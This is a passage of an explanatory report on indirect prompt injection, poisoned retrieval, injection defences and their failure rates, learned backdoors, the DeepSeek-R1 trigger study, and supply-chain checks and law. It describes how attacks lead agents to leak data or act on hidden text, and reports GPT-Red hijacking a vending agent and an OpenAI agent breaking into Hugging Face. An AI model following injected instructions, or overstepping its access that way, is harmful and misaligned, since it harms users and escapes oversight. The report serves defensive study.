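Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, people had mostly assumed that the person attacking a model was the one typing to it. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools, and applications they had built with GPT-4.

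The researchers described several ways to deliver the text. An attacker can put it on a web page and wait for a search to find it, send it by email, or trick users into pasting it themselves. Bing Chat could read the page open in a user's browser, and it followed instructions there that the user could not see. They also warned that an assistant with long-term memory might save the instructions and follow them in later conversations, and that one that reads and writes email could spread them to other people. They found that the attacker sometimes only had to state a goal, and the model worked out the steps.

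In 2025, researchers at the firm Aim Security reported EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. This widely used office product answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question, it could send internal information to the outsider, even if the employee never clicked on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers, and said it knew of no affected customers.

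In another attack from 2025, which outside researchers reported to OpenAI, an email imitated an ordinary message about staff changes. The attack succeeded in half of the researchers' tests when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails on that subject. OpenAI says that effective attacks increasingly resemble the tricks fraudsters use on people rather than blunt commands.

### Poisoned retrieval databases

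Many assistants search a database before they answer. The software splits documents into passages and turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with the question q, and retrieves the passages z with the highest similarity:

similarity = cos(E(q), E(z))

Some software searches a database for passages similar to a user's question and gives them to the model to read. An attacker who can add documents to that database needs a passage that is similar enough to the question for the software to retrieve and that then changes the model's answer. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou and colleagues added five such passages per targeted question to a database of millions of texts, and the model gave their chosen false answer about 90% of the time.

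An attacker needs to poison only a tiny fraction of the database, as with the pretraining backdoors. The reason is simpler here, since the model receives only the few passages that the search returns. However, the attacker must guess what people will ask. A poisoned passage may also contain only a false statement and no instructions. Training a model to ignore instructions in documents would not protect against false statements, because the model is supposed to rely on what the documents say.

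### Defences that rely on the model's judgement

Researchers often test defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It has 97 tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel, with hostile instructions planted in the material that the agent reads. It measures both how many attacks succeed and how many of the user's tasks the agent completes, because an agent could avoid every attack by refusing to do anything.

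Developers can mark outside text in the prompt, or repeat the user's request after it. They can also train the model to rank instructions by their source, as Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). In their training examples, the system prompt outranks the user, who outranks web pages and other tool results. When a lower-ranked instruction conflicts with a higher-ranked one, the model is trained to answer as if the lower-ranked one were absent. Other examples contain lower-ranked instructions that fit the task, so that the model does not learn to ignore all of them.

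A detector is a separate model that classifies incoming text as safe or hostile. MELON, a more elaborate detector, runs the agent again with a neutral request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call was probably caused by text in the document rather than by the user's request.

Several of these defences did very well against fixed sets of known attacks. On AgentDojo, such attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against prompts that marked text or repeated a request, and 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection. Nasr and colleagues then tested attacks designed for each defence, using automated searches and a contest with more than 500 participants. The table shows the results of the automated attacks.

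| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text so that the model can tell trusted from untrusted parts | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to resist injected instructions | 96% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to keep to its task | Every case tested |
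| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect hostile text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detects hostile text | 71% |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the agent | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

The human contestants did even better than the automated search. In a selected set of cases where the researchers compared the two, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants, as a group, succeeded in every case.

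These rates do not show how often attacks succeed in practice. The researchers wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, so they gave the attackers plenty of computing power, and the search against the detectors used each detector's confidence score, which a stranger sending an email would not have. They still recommend detectors as one layer of protection, since these are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks. But the successful attacks often looked like ordinary office text, and a detector strict enough to catch them would also block many harmless documents.

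### CaMeL: keeping untrusted text away from decisions

None of the 12 defences changed which parts of the system could choose an action. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zürich described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), does. It develops Simon Willison's idea of a planner and a quarantined model. For the question about the bakery, it would work roughly like this:

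1. The planner reads only the user's question. It writes a short program that opens the bakery's page, finds the Sunday opening time and shows it to the user.
2. The quarantined model reads the page and returns the opening time. It cannot call any tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It records where each piece of data came from and, before every tool call, checks whether the operator's rules allow that data to be used there.

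The sentence about the party can no longer create a calendar event, because the program has no step that does so. Rewording the sentence would not help the attacker, because this protection does not depend on the model recognising it as hostile.

In AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with this protection, compared with 84% for a system without it. That seems a modest loss for an office assistant, though it would vary with the task. CaMeL works least well when the user wants a document to determine the actions, as in "do whatever my manager asks in this email". The operator also has to write the rules, and if they require confirmation too often, users will learn to click "yes" without reading.

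The guarantee covers actions but doesn't ensure that the information is true. The bakery's page could still give the wrong opening time, or a poisoned database could supply a false answer. If the user had asked for the opening time to be added to her calendar, the false time would go there too.

David C also recommends using ordinary software to limit what the system can do. He passes on a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, it should have only that person's privileges. An assistant would then have no access to sensitive tools while reading email from strangers. OpenAI applies a narrower limit in ChatGPT. If the assistant is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, the software either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer.

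### How well do current models resist injection?

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition. Its co-authors include staff of the British and American government AI institutes and of several developers of widely used models. According to Gray Swan, the security firm that ran the competition, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models in three weeks. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent did something harmful and hid it from the user. About 3% of attempts (8,648) succeeded. Every model failed at least sometimes, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

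As with the agent backdoors, the success rate rises when an attacker can keep trying. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from another Gray Swan test of the same model, which used particularly strong attacks. The last column shows what the rate would be if each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success.

| Attempts | Measured success rate | Expected if attempts were independent |
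|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

The gap at 100 attempts suggests that some situations are much harder to attack than others. An attacker who could try 100 times would still succeed more than half the time. The single-attempt rate was about nine times the rate in the competition, so the result depends heavily on which attacks the testers choose.

Models released in 2026 resist prompt injection much better. In OpenAI's internal tests of indirect injection, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). OpenAI reports that the rate fell to 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and a success rate of 2.0%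 after 15 attempts in a more general Gray Swan test.

Part of this progress comes from training against automated attackers. OpenAI's attacker, GPT-Red, learned by playing against models that were learning to resist it. It earned a reward for each successful injection, and its opponents earned one for resisting and still finishing their task. In a copy of the competition, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. It also took control of a vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office, cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from its public models and uses its attacks to train them.

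But OpenAI's internal tests also use GPT-Red's attacks, so a model trained on those attacks has an advantage. Attack success rates were higher in external testing. On 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan selected, the estimated success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% may not be comparable, though both are results from Gray Swan after 15 attempts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes 20.0% and OpenAI's system card gives 27.0%, so the versions of the test or the models' settings probably differed. The order of models can also change between tests. In the figures from Schneier on Security, Sol was the most robust of the three GPT-5.6 models and Luna the least, but TechRepublic reports the reverse order in OpenAI's internal test.

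How often attacks succeed also depends on the setting. According to VentureBeat, an automated attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, and in 2.09% with Anthropic's additional safeguards on. A buyer therefore needs results for the tools that the agent will use.

### Can anyone solve the problem?

In the NCSC's December 2025 article, David C says that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. He advises organisations to make attacks harder, limit the damage and keep logs that would reveal an attacker's failed attempts. He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. He is also wary of products that claim to stop prompt injection altogether.

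OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in the same month. It compared prompt injection to scams aimed at people and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", but expected to keep reducing the risk. In March 2026, it argued that developers should design systems to limit the harm from successful attacks, much as a company limits the refunds a customer service worker can approve. It added that an extremely intelligent model should eventually resist such manipulation better than a person can. Its later results with GPT-Red and Astra suggest that the risk can be reduced, but it still reports some successful attacks.

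Schneier on Security goes further and says that preventing prompt injection is known to be impossible in general, though it praises the progress in specific cases. The NCSC's more cautious wording seems better supported. Training alone gives no guarantee because the model has no built-in boundary, but this does not prove that every possible system must fail. CaMeL provides a guarantee for a limited class of actions by putting the boundary outside the model.

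The difference between a very low success rate for attacks and a guarantee against them matters most for systems that read a lot of text. At Astra's rate of 0.21%, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts like those in OpenAI's test could expect about two successes. That may be acceptable if the worst result is an unwanted calendar entry, but not if the agent can transfer money without a person's approval.

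### Prompt injection compared with a backdoor

Prompt injection requires access to something the model will read, but not the earlier access to its training data or weights that a backdoor requires. Greshake and colleagues point out that injection takes less skill and money, and almost no knowledge of the model. It also works on a model from an honest developer with a clean supply chain, so checking where a model came from does not prevent it.

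An attacker who injects text has less control than one who plants a backdoor. The model may follow the user's request or its training instead, and the injection usually stops working once someone deletes the text, whereas a backdoor stays in the model. An investigator can also find the injected instruction in the input afterwards. A backdoor's trigger may look like an ordinary word or file name, and reading it does not show what the model will do.

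An attacker can also place a backdoor's trigger in a web page or email that the model reads. The trigger does not need to contain an instruction, so training a model to rank instructions may not help.

A design like CaMeL should stop some of these combined attacks. If the trigger is in a web page, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model cannot call tools. But if the trigger is in the user's own request, as with the company file paths in Hu and colleagues' experiments, the planner reads it and can write the attacker's command into the program. Only the rules on tool calls could then stop the attack.

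## Have backdoored models been found in use, and what checks does the supply chain have?

Security companies have found hundreds of malicious model files on public sites, but there is no well-known, confirmed case of an attacker planting a learned backdoor in a widely used model. News reports often confuse malicious files with learned backdoors. The Next Web (2026), for example, writes that two security firms found models with "hidden backdoors" on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, but the firms had found ordinary hostile code in model files. Other reports describe demonstrations, such as Microsoft's Lazarus, in which researchers plant a learned backdoor themselves.

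### Model files that run hostile code

A model file needs only the weights and a description of how they fit together. But many developers save models with pickle, a Python tool. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding whatever the developer saved, and these can include any Python code. As heise online's *Hugging Face* explains, loading the file can run that code. Some malicious files opened a connection that let an attacker control the victim's computer.

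The code in this attack runs when someone loads the file, so it needs no trigger in a prompt and would work even if the weights were useless.

Estimates of how common such files are depend on what people count. By about mid-2024, the security firm Protect AI had scanned more than 400,000 models for any that could run arbitrary code. JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026) counted only models with a working malicious payload, such as code that steals passwords.

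| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | To about mid-2024 | Able to run arbitrary code, out of more than 400,000 | 3,354 |
| JFrog | 2025 | Carrying a working malicious payload | 495 |
| Protect AI, according to The Next Web | To May 2026 | "Unsafe or suspicious", out of more than 4 million | 51,700 |

The largest number probably includes many harmless models, because honest developers also use features that can run code. JFrog's figure is a better guide to actual attacks. Hugging Face gained 1.4 million models in 2025, and JFrog found about one malicious model for every 2,800 new ones. That year JFrog also found 171,592 malicious packages in npm, a public collection of JavaScript software, so attackers still seem to put far more effort into ordinary software.

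The number of files is a poor measure of the harm they do. JFrog describes one npm campaign in which eight packages leaked 83,000 secrets, and another in which about 80,000 packages carried no direct payload. JFrog and Protect AI both sell security products, so they have an interest in showing that the problem is large.

Hugging Face scans uploaded files but misses some unsafe ones. Of the 3,354 models in Protect AI's first count, 1,347 had no "unsafe" label on the site.

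Some file formats cannot hold executable code, which removes the need to scan for it. The best-known one, safetensors, stores the weights with their names and dimensions. According to Hive Security, PyTorch, a popular program for building and running models, has restricted what it loads from pickle files by default since version 2.6. Some models still come with separate program code, which the user has to trust or inspect.

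Neither change affects a learned backdoor. If someone saved the German-switching model in the safetensors format, it would still answer "florbix" messages in German, because the rule is in the weights.

### Why the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence

Researchers created the learned backdoors described in earlier sections, except for those in Gaperon, which its developers planted openly. But people could easily have missed a real attack.

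Site-wide scanners mostly look for hostile code, which a learned backdoor does not contain. There is also no obvious place to report one. Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, collected known vulnerabilities in software libraries from a public database. They found no standard database like it for models, so they searched users' discussions instead.

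A victim might also see the payload without recognising it. If a model adds a security hole to a program, the hole looks like a mistake that models make anyway. If an agent runs a strange command, an investigator may blame prompt injection. To trace the command to a backdoor, she would need the exact input and the same version of the model, and would have to think to test for a trigger.

Even a careful search could miss many backdoored models. If someone tested 1,000 randomly chosen models with a perfect detector and found no backdoors, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. That would be about 4,200 of 1.4 million models.

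Learned backdoors are probably rare so far, since there are no known cases and attackers have easier methods. A malicious file works as soon as someone loads it, and prompt injection requires no access to the model. However, nobody has the data to say how rare learned backdoors are.

An attacker who broke into a site that hosts models could replace a popular one. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face found no sign that the agent had altered public models, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and a later timeline in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such findings have limits.

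### Did DeepSeek's model have a backdoor?

The hardest case to classify is DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion weights that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that R1 wrote less secure code when its system prompt mentioned certain subjects that are politically sensitive in China, including Tibet, the Uyghurs and the spiritual movement Falun Gong.

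CrowdStrike, an American security company, ran the published weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results. Its researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 versions of the system prompt. The plain version told the model only that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. The others added who the code was for, where they were based, or both. None of this was relevant to the tasks. The researchers ran each combination five times:

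50 × 121 × 5 = 30,250 answers

Another language model then graded the security of each answer on a scale from 1 to 5.

R1's answers contained vulnerable code 19% of the time with the plain prompt, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%. The rate rose by 8.2 percentage points, a relative increase of 43%.

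Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 answers, about 20 more than the plain prompt's rate would give. If the 19% also comes from 250 answers, a simple statistical test gives about a 3% chance of a gap at least this large when the wording has no effect. That would be fairly good evidence if the researchers had tested only this addition, but they tested 120, so a few gaps this large would probably appear by chance.

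CrowdStrike says that several additions had statistically significant effects, but does not explain how it tested them or whether it corrected for the number of comparisons. The effects involved related political subjects, which is more persuasive than the Tibet figure alone.

The grading leaves some doubt about the result. A person checked 85 answers and found that the grading model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. Random errors would tend to hide a difference between prompts rather than create one. But if the grader judged code that mentioned a controversial group more harshly, that could explain part of the result.

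CrowdStrike also asked R1 to build a complete web application for a Uyghur community. Every version had severe security holes, and in one example anyone could open the administrator's page. A similar request for a football fan club produced less serious flaws. R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the whole answer in its written reasoning. Western models almost never refused. CrowdStrike ran R1 without outside filters, so the refusals must have come from its weights.

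None of this shows that DeepSeek sabotaged the code. CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to determine the cause, and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow subject unintentionally changes a model's behaviour elsewhere. Chinese rules require AI services to follow "core socialist values". Training R1 to follow them may have taught it to associate certain names with something bad, which may make it behave worse in general when it reads them. A simpler possibility is that training a model to refuse requests about a subject also makes its answers worse when it doesn't refuse.

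VentureBeat nevertheless described DeepSeek as "weaponizing" compliance with Chinese regulations, which implies an intention that CrowdStrike did not claim.

R1's behaviour is a backdoor only if somebody planted it on purpose, and outsiders cannot tell whether anyone did from the model's answers alone. If it is a backdoor, it would be much weaker than the ones Syros and colleagues planted, since nearly three-quarters of the answers to the Tibet prompt were not vulnerable.

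The behaviour also seems to have spread to a smaller model, based on Meta's Llama, that DeepSeek trained on answers from R1. CrowdStrike found that this model often showed even stronger biases than R1. A company could therefore be exposed to such a fault without using R1 itself.

Insecure code can harm a user whether or not anyone intended it, and CrowdStrike advises companies to test a model in the setting where they will use it. But even a tester who suspects the right phrase needs about 410 answers with it and 410 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase as small as this one, from 19% to 27.2%.

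### What the available checks can stop

A digital signature lets a user check that a model file is the one its publisher released. If someone edits even one weight, the check fails. Signatures would help against an attacker who steals the password to a publisher's account, because the attacker could not sign a replacement model without the publisher's secret key. JFrog found 524 Hugging Face access tokens, which work like passwords, in public software files, and 454 were still active. Someone with such a token might be able to replace a model, but not sign it.

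A signature does not show that the model was safe when the publisher signed it. Compressing or merging a model creates a new file, which needs its own signature. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) notes that attackers may obtain signing keys, and that many publishers don't sign their models because no standard is widely established.

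An AI bill of materials lists what went into a model or application, such as the base model, datasets and software libraries. The list cannot reveal an unknown backdoor, but if someone finds one in a base model, other developers can check their own lists to see whether they used that model. This could save a lot of work, since Ma and colleagues found that 42.8% of the models they studied depended on other models.

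A bill of materials is only as reliable as the information in it. Of 3,859 applications that Ma and colleagues examined, 2,008 named the models they used and only 308 directly mentioned their datasets. Much of what the researchers learned about the models' origins came from descriptions written by the uploaders. Batzolis and colleagues warn that an attacker can forge a bill of materials, and that a very detailed one may help attackers choose a target.

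Provenance tools record how developers made a model, including where the data came from and how they processed it. If developers sign the record of each step, a buyer can check that nobody has substituted a dataset or added an undocumented round of fine-tuning. But an accurate record of poisoned web pages would not reveal that they were poisoned. Attackers can also tamper with unprotected records.

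Companies may overestimate their own checks. In JFrog's survey of 1,508 software and security professionals, 96% said their organisation kept a list of approved models. JFrog argues that such a list is not a security check unless someone scans the models on it.

Filtering data before training can remove gibberish, suspicious repetition and files that no longer match their published fingerprints. It works less well on poisoned text that looks like normal writing, such as the prose statements that produced Hu and colleagues' most effective backdoor. A developer who downloads a finished model cannot filter the data that someone else used to train it.

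Limits on what an agent may do are useful even if nobody suspects a backdoor. An operator can run a coding agent in an isolated environment, give it access to one project, block unknown internet addresses and require approval before it deletes anything. These limits would stop many of the payloads that Minnich and colleagues warn about in *Trained to betray*. They also help against prompt injection and mistakes, because they apply to an action whatever caused it. But an agent that writes software must be allowed to change code, so they would not stop it from adding a security hole.

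| Check | Backdoors it could stop | Backdoors it could not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Safe file formats | None, though they stop hostile code in the file | Any learned backdoor |
| Signatures | One that an outsider adds to a published model | One that was there before signing, or that the publisher planted |
| Bills of materials | A known one in a listed component | An unknown one, or one in a component missing from the list |
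| Provenance tools | One from a substituted dataset or undocumented training | One from poisoned data that the developer used unknowingly |
| Data filtering | One that depends on conspicuous poisoned text | One from ordinary-looking text or edited weights |
| Limits on agents | One whose payload is a blocked action | One whose payload is false information, insecure code or a permitted action |

Signatures and provenance records are most useful when the buyer already has good reason to trust the publisher. Otherwise, the buyer has to rely on limits on the model and on the backdoor detectors described earlier, which may miss backdoors or raise false alarms.

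### Official guidance and law

NIST AI 100-2, a taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, is voluntary guidance. It recommends scanning model files, using safe formats and checking downloaded training data against published fingerprints. It also suggests that developers treat a model as an untrusted component and design the application to limit the damage the model's output can do.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes a list of the ten main risks in applications that use language models. The 2025 edition has separate entries for the supply chain and for data and model poisoning. OWASP warns that poisoning can create a backdoor that is hard to find by testing. Following the list is voluntary, though companies often use such lists to plan security reviews.

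The European Union's AI Act is binding, and its Article 15 requires "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to resist outsiders' attempts to change their behavior. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of training data and pretrained components. The article also covers inputs designed to make a model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

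These duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that July. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules.

Batzolis and colleagues examined which stages of a model's life are covered by the AI Act, a NIST risk management framework and an international standard. They found that most requirements to produce evidence, such as logs and reports, apply around the time of deployment. Developers make the most important decisions about data and training much earlier, when regulators can see least. This is a judgement based on reading the rules, and the study did not measure how well they work.

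Article 15 covers those earlier stages, because it names poisoned data and components. But the duty falls on the company that provides the high-risk system, and that company may have downloaded the model from someone else and never seen its training data. It can document its precautions, but no existing test can prove that the model has no backdoor.
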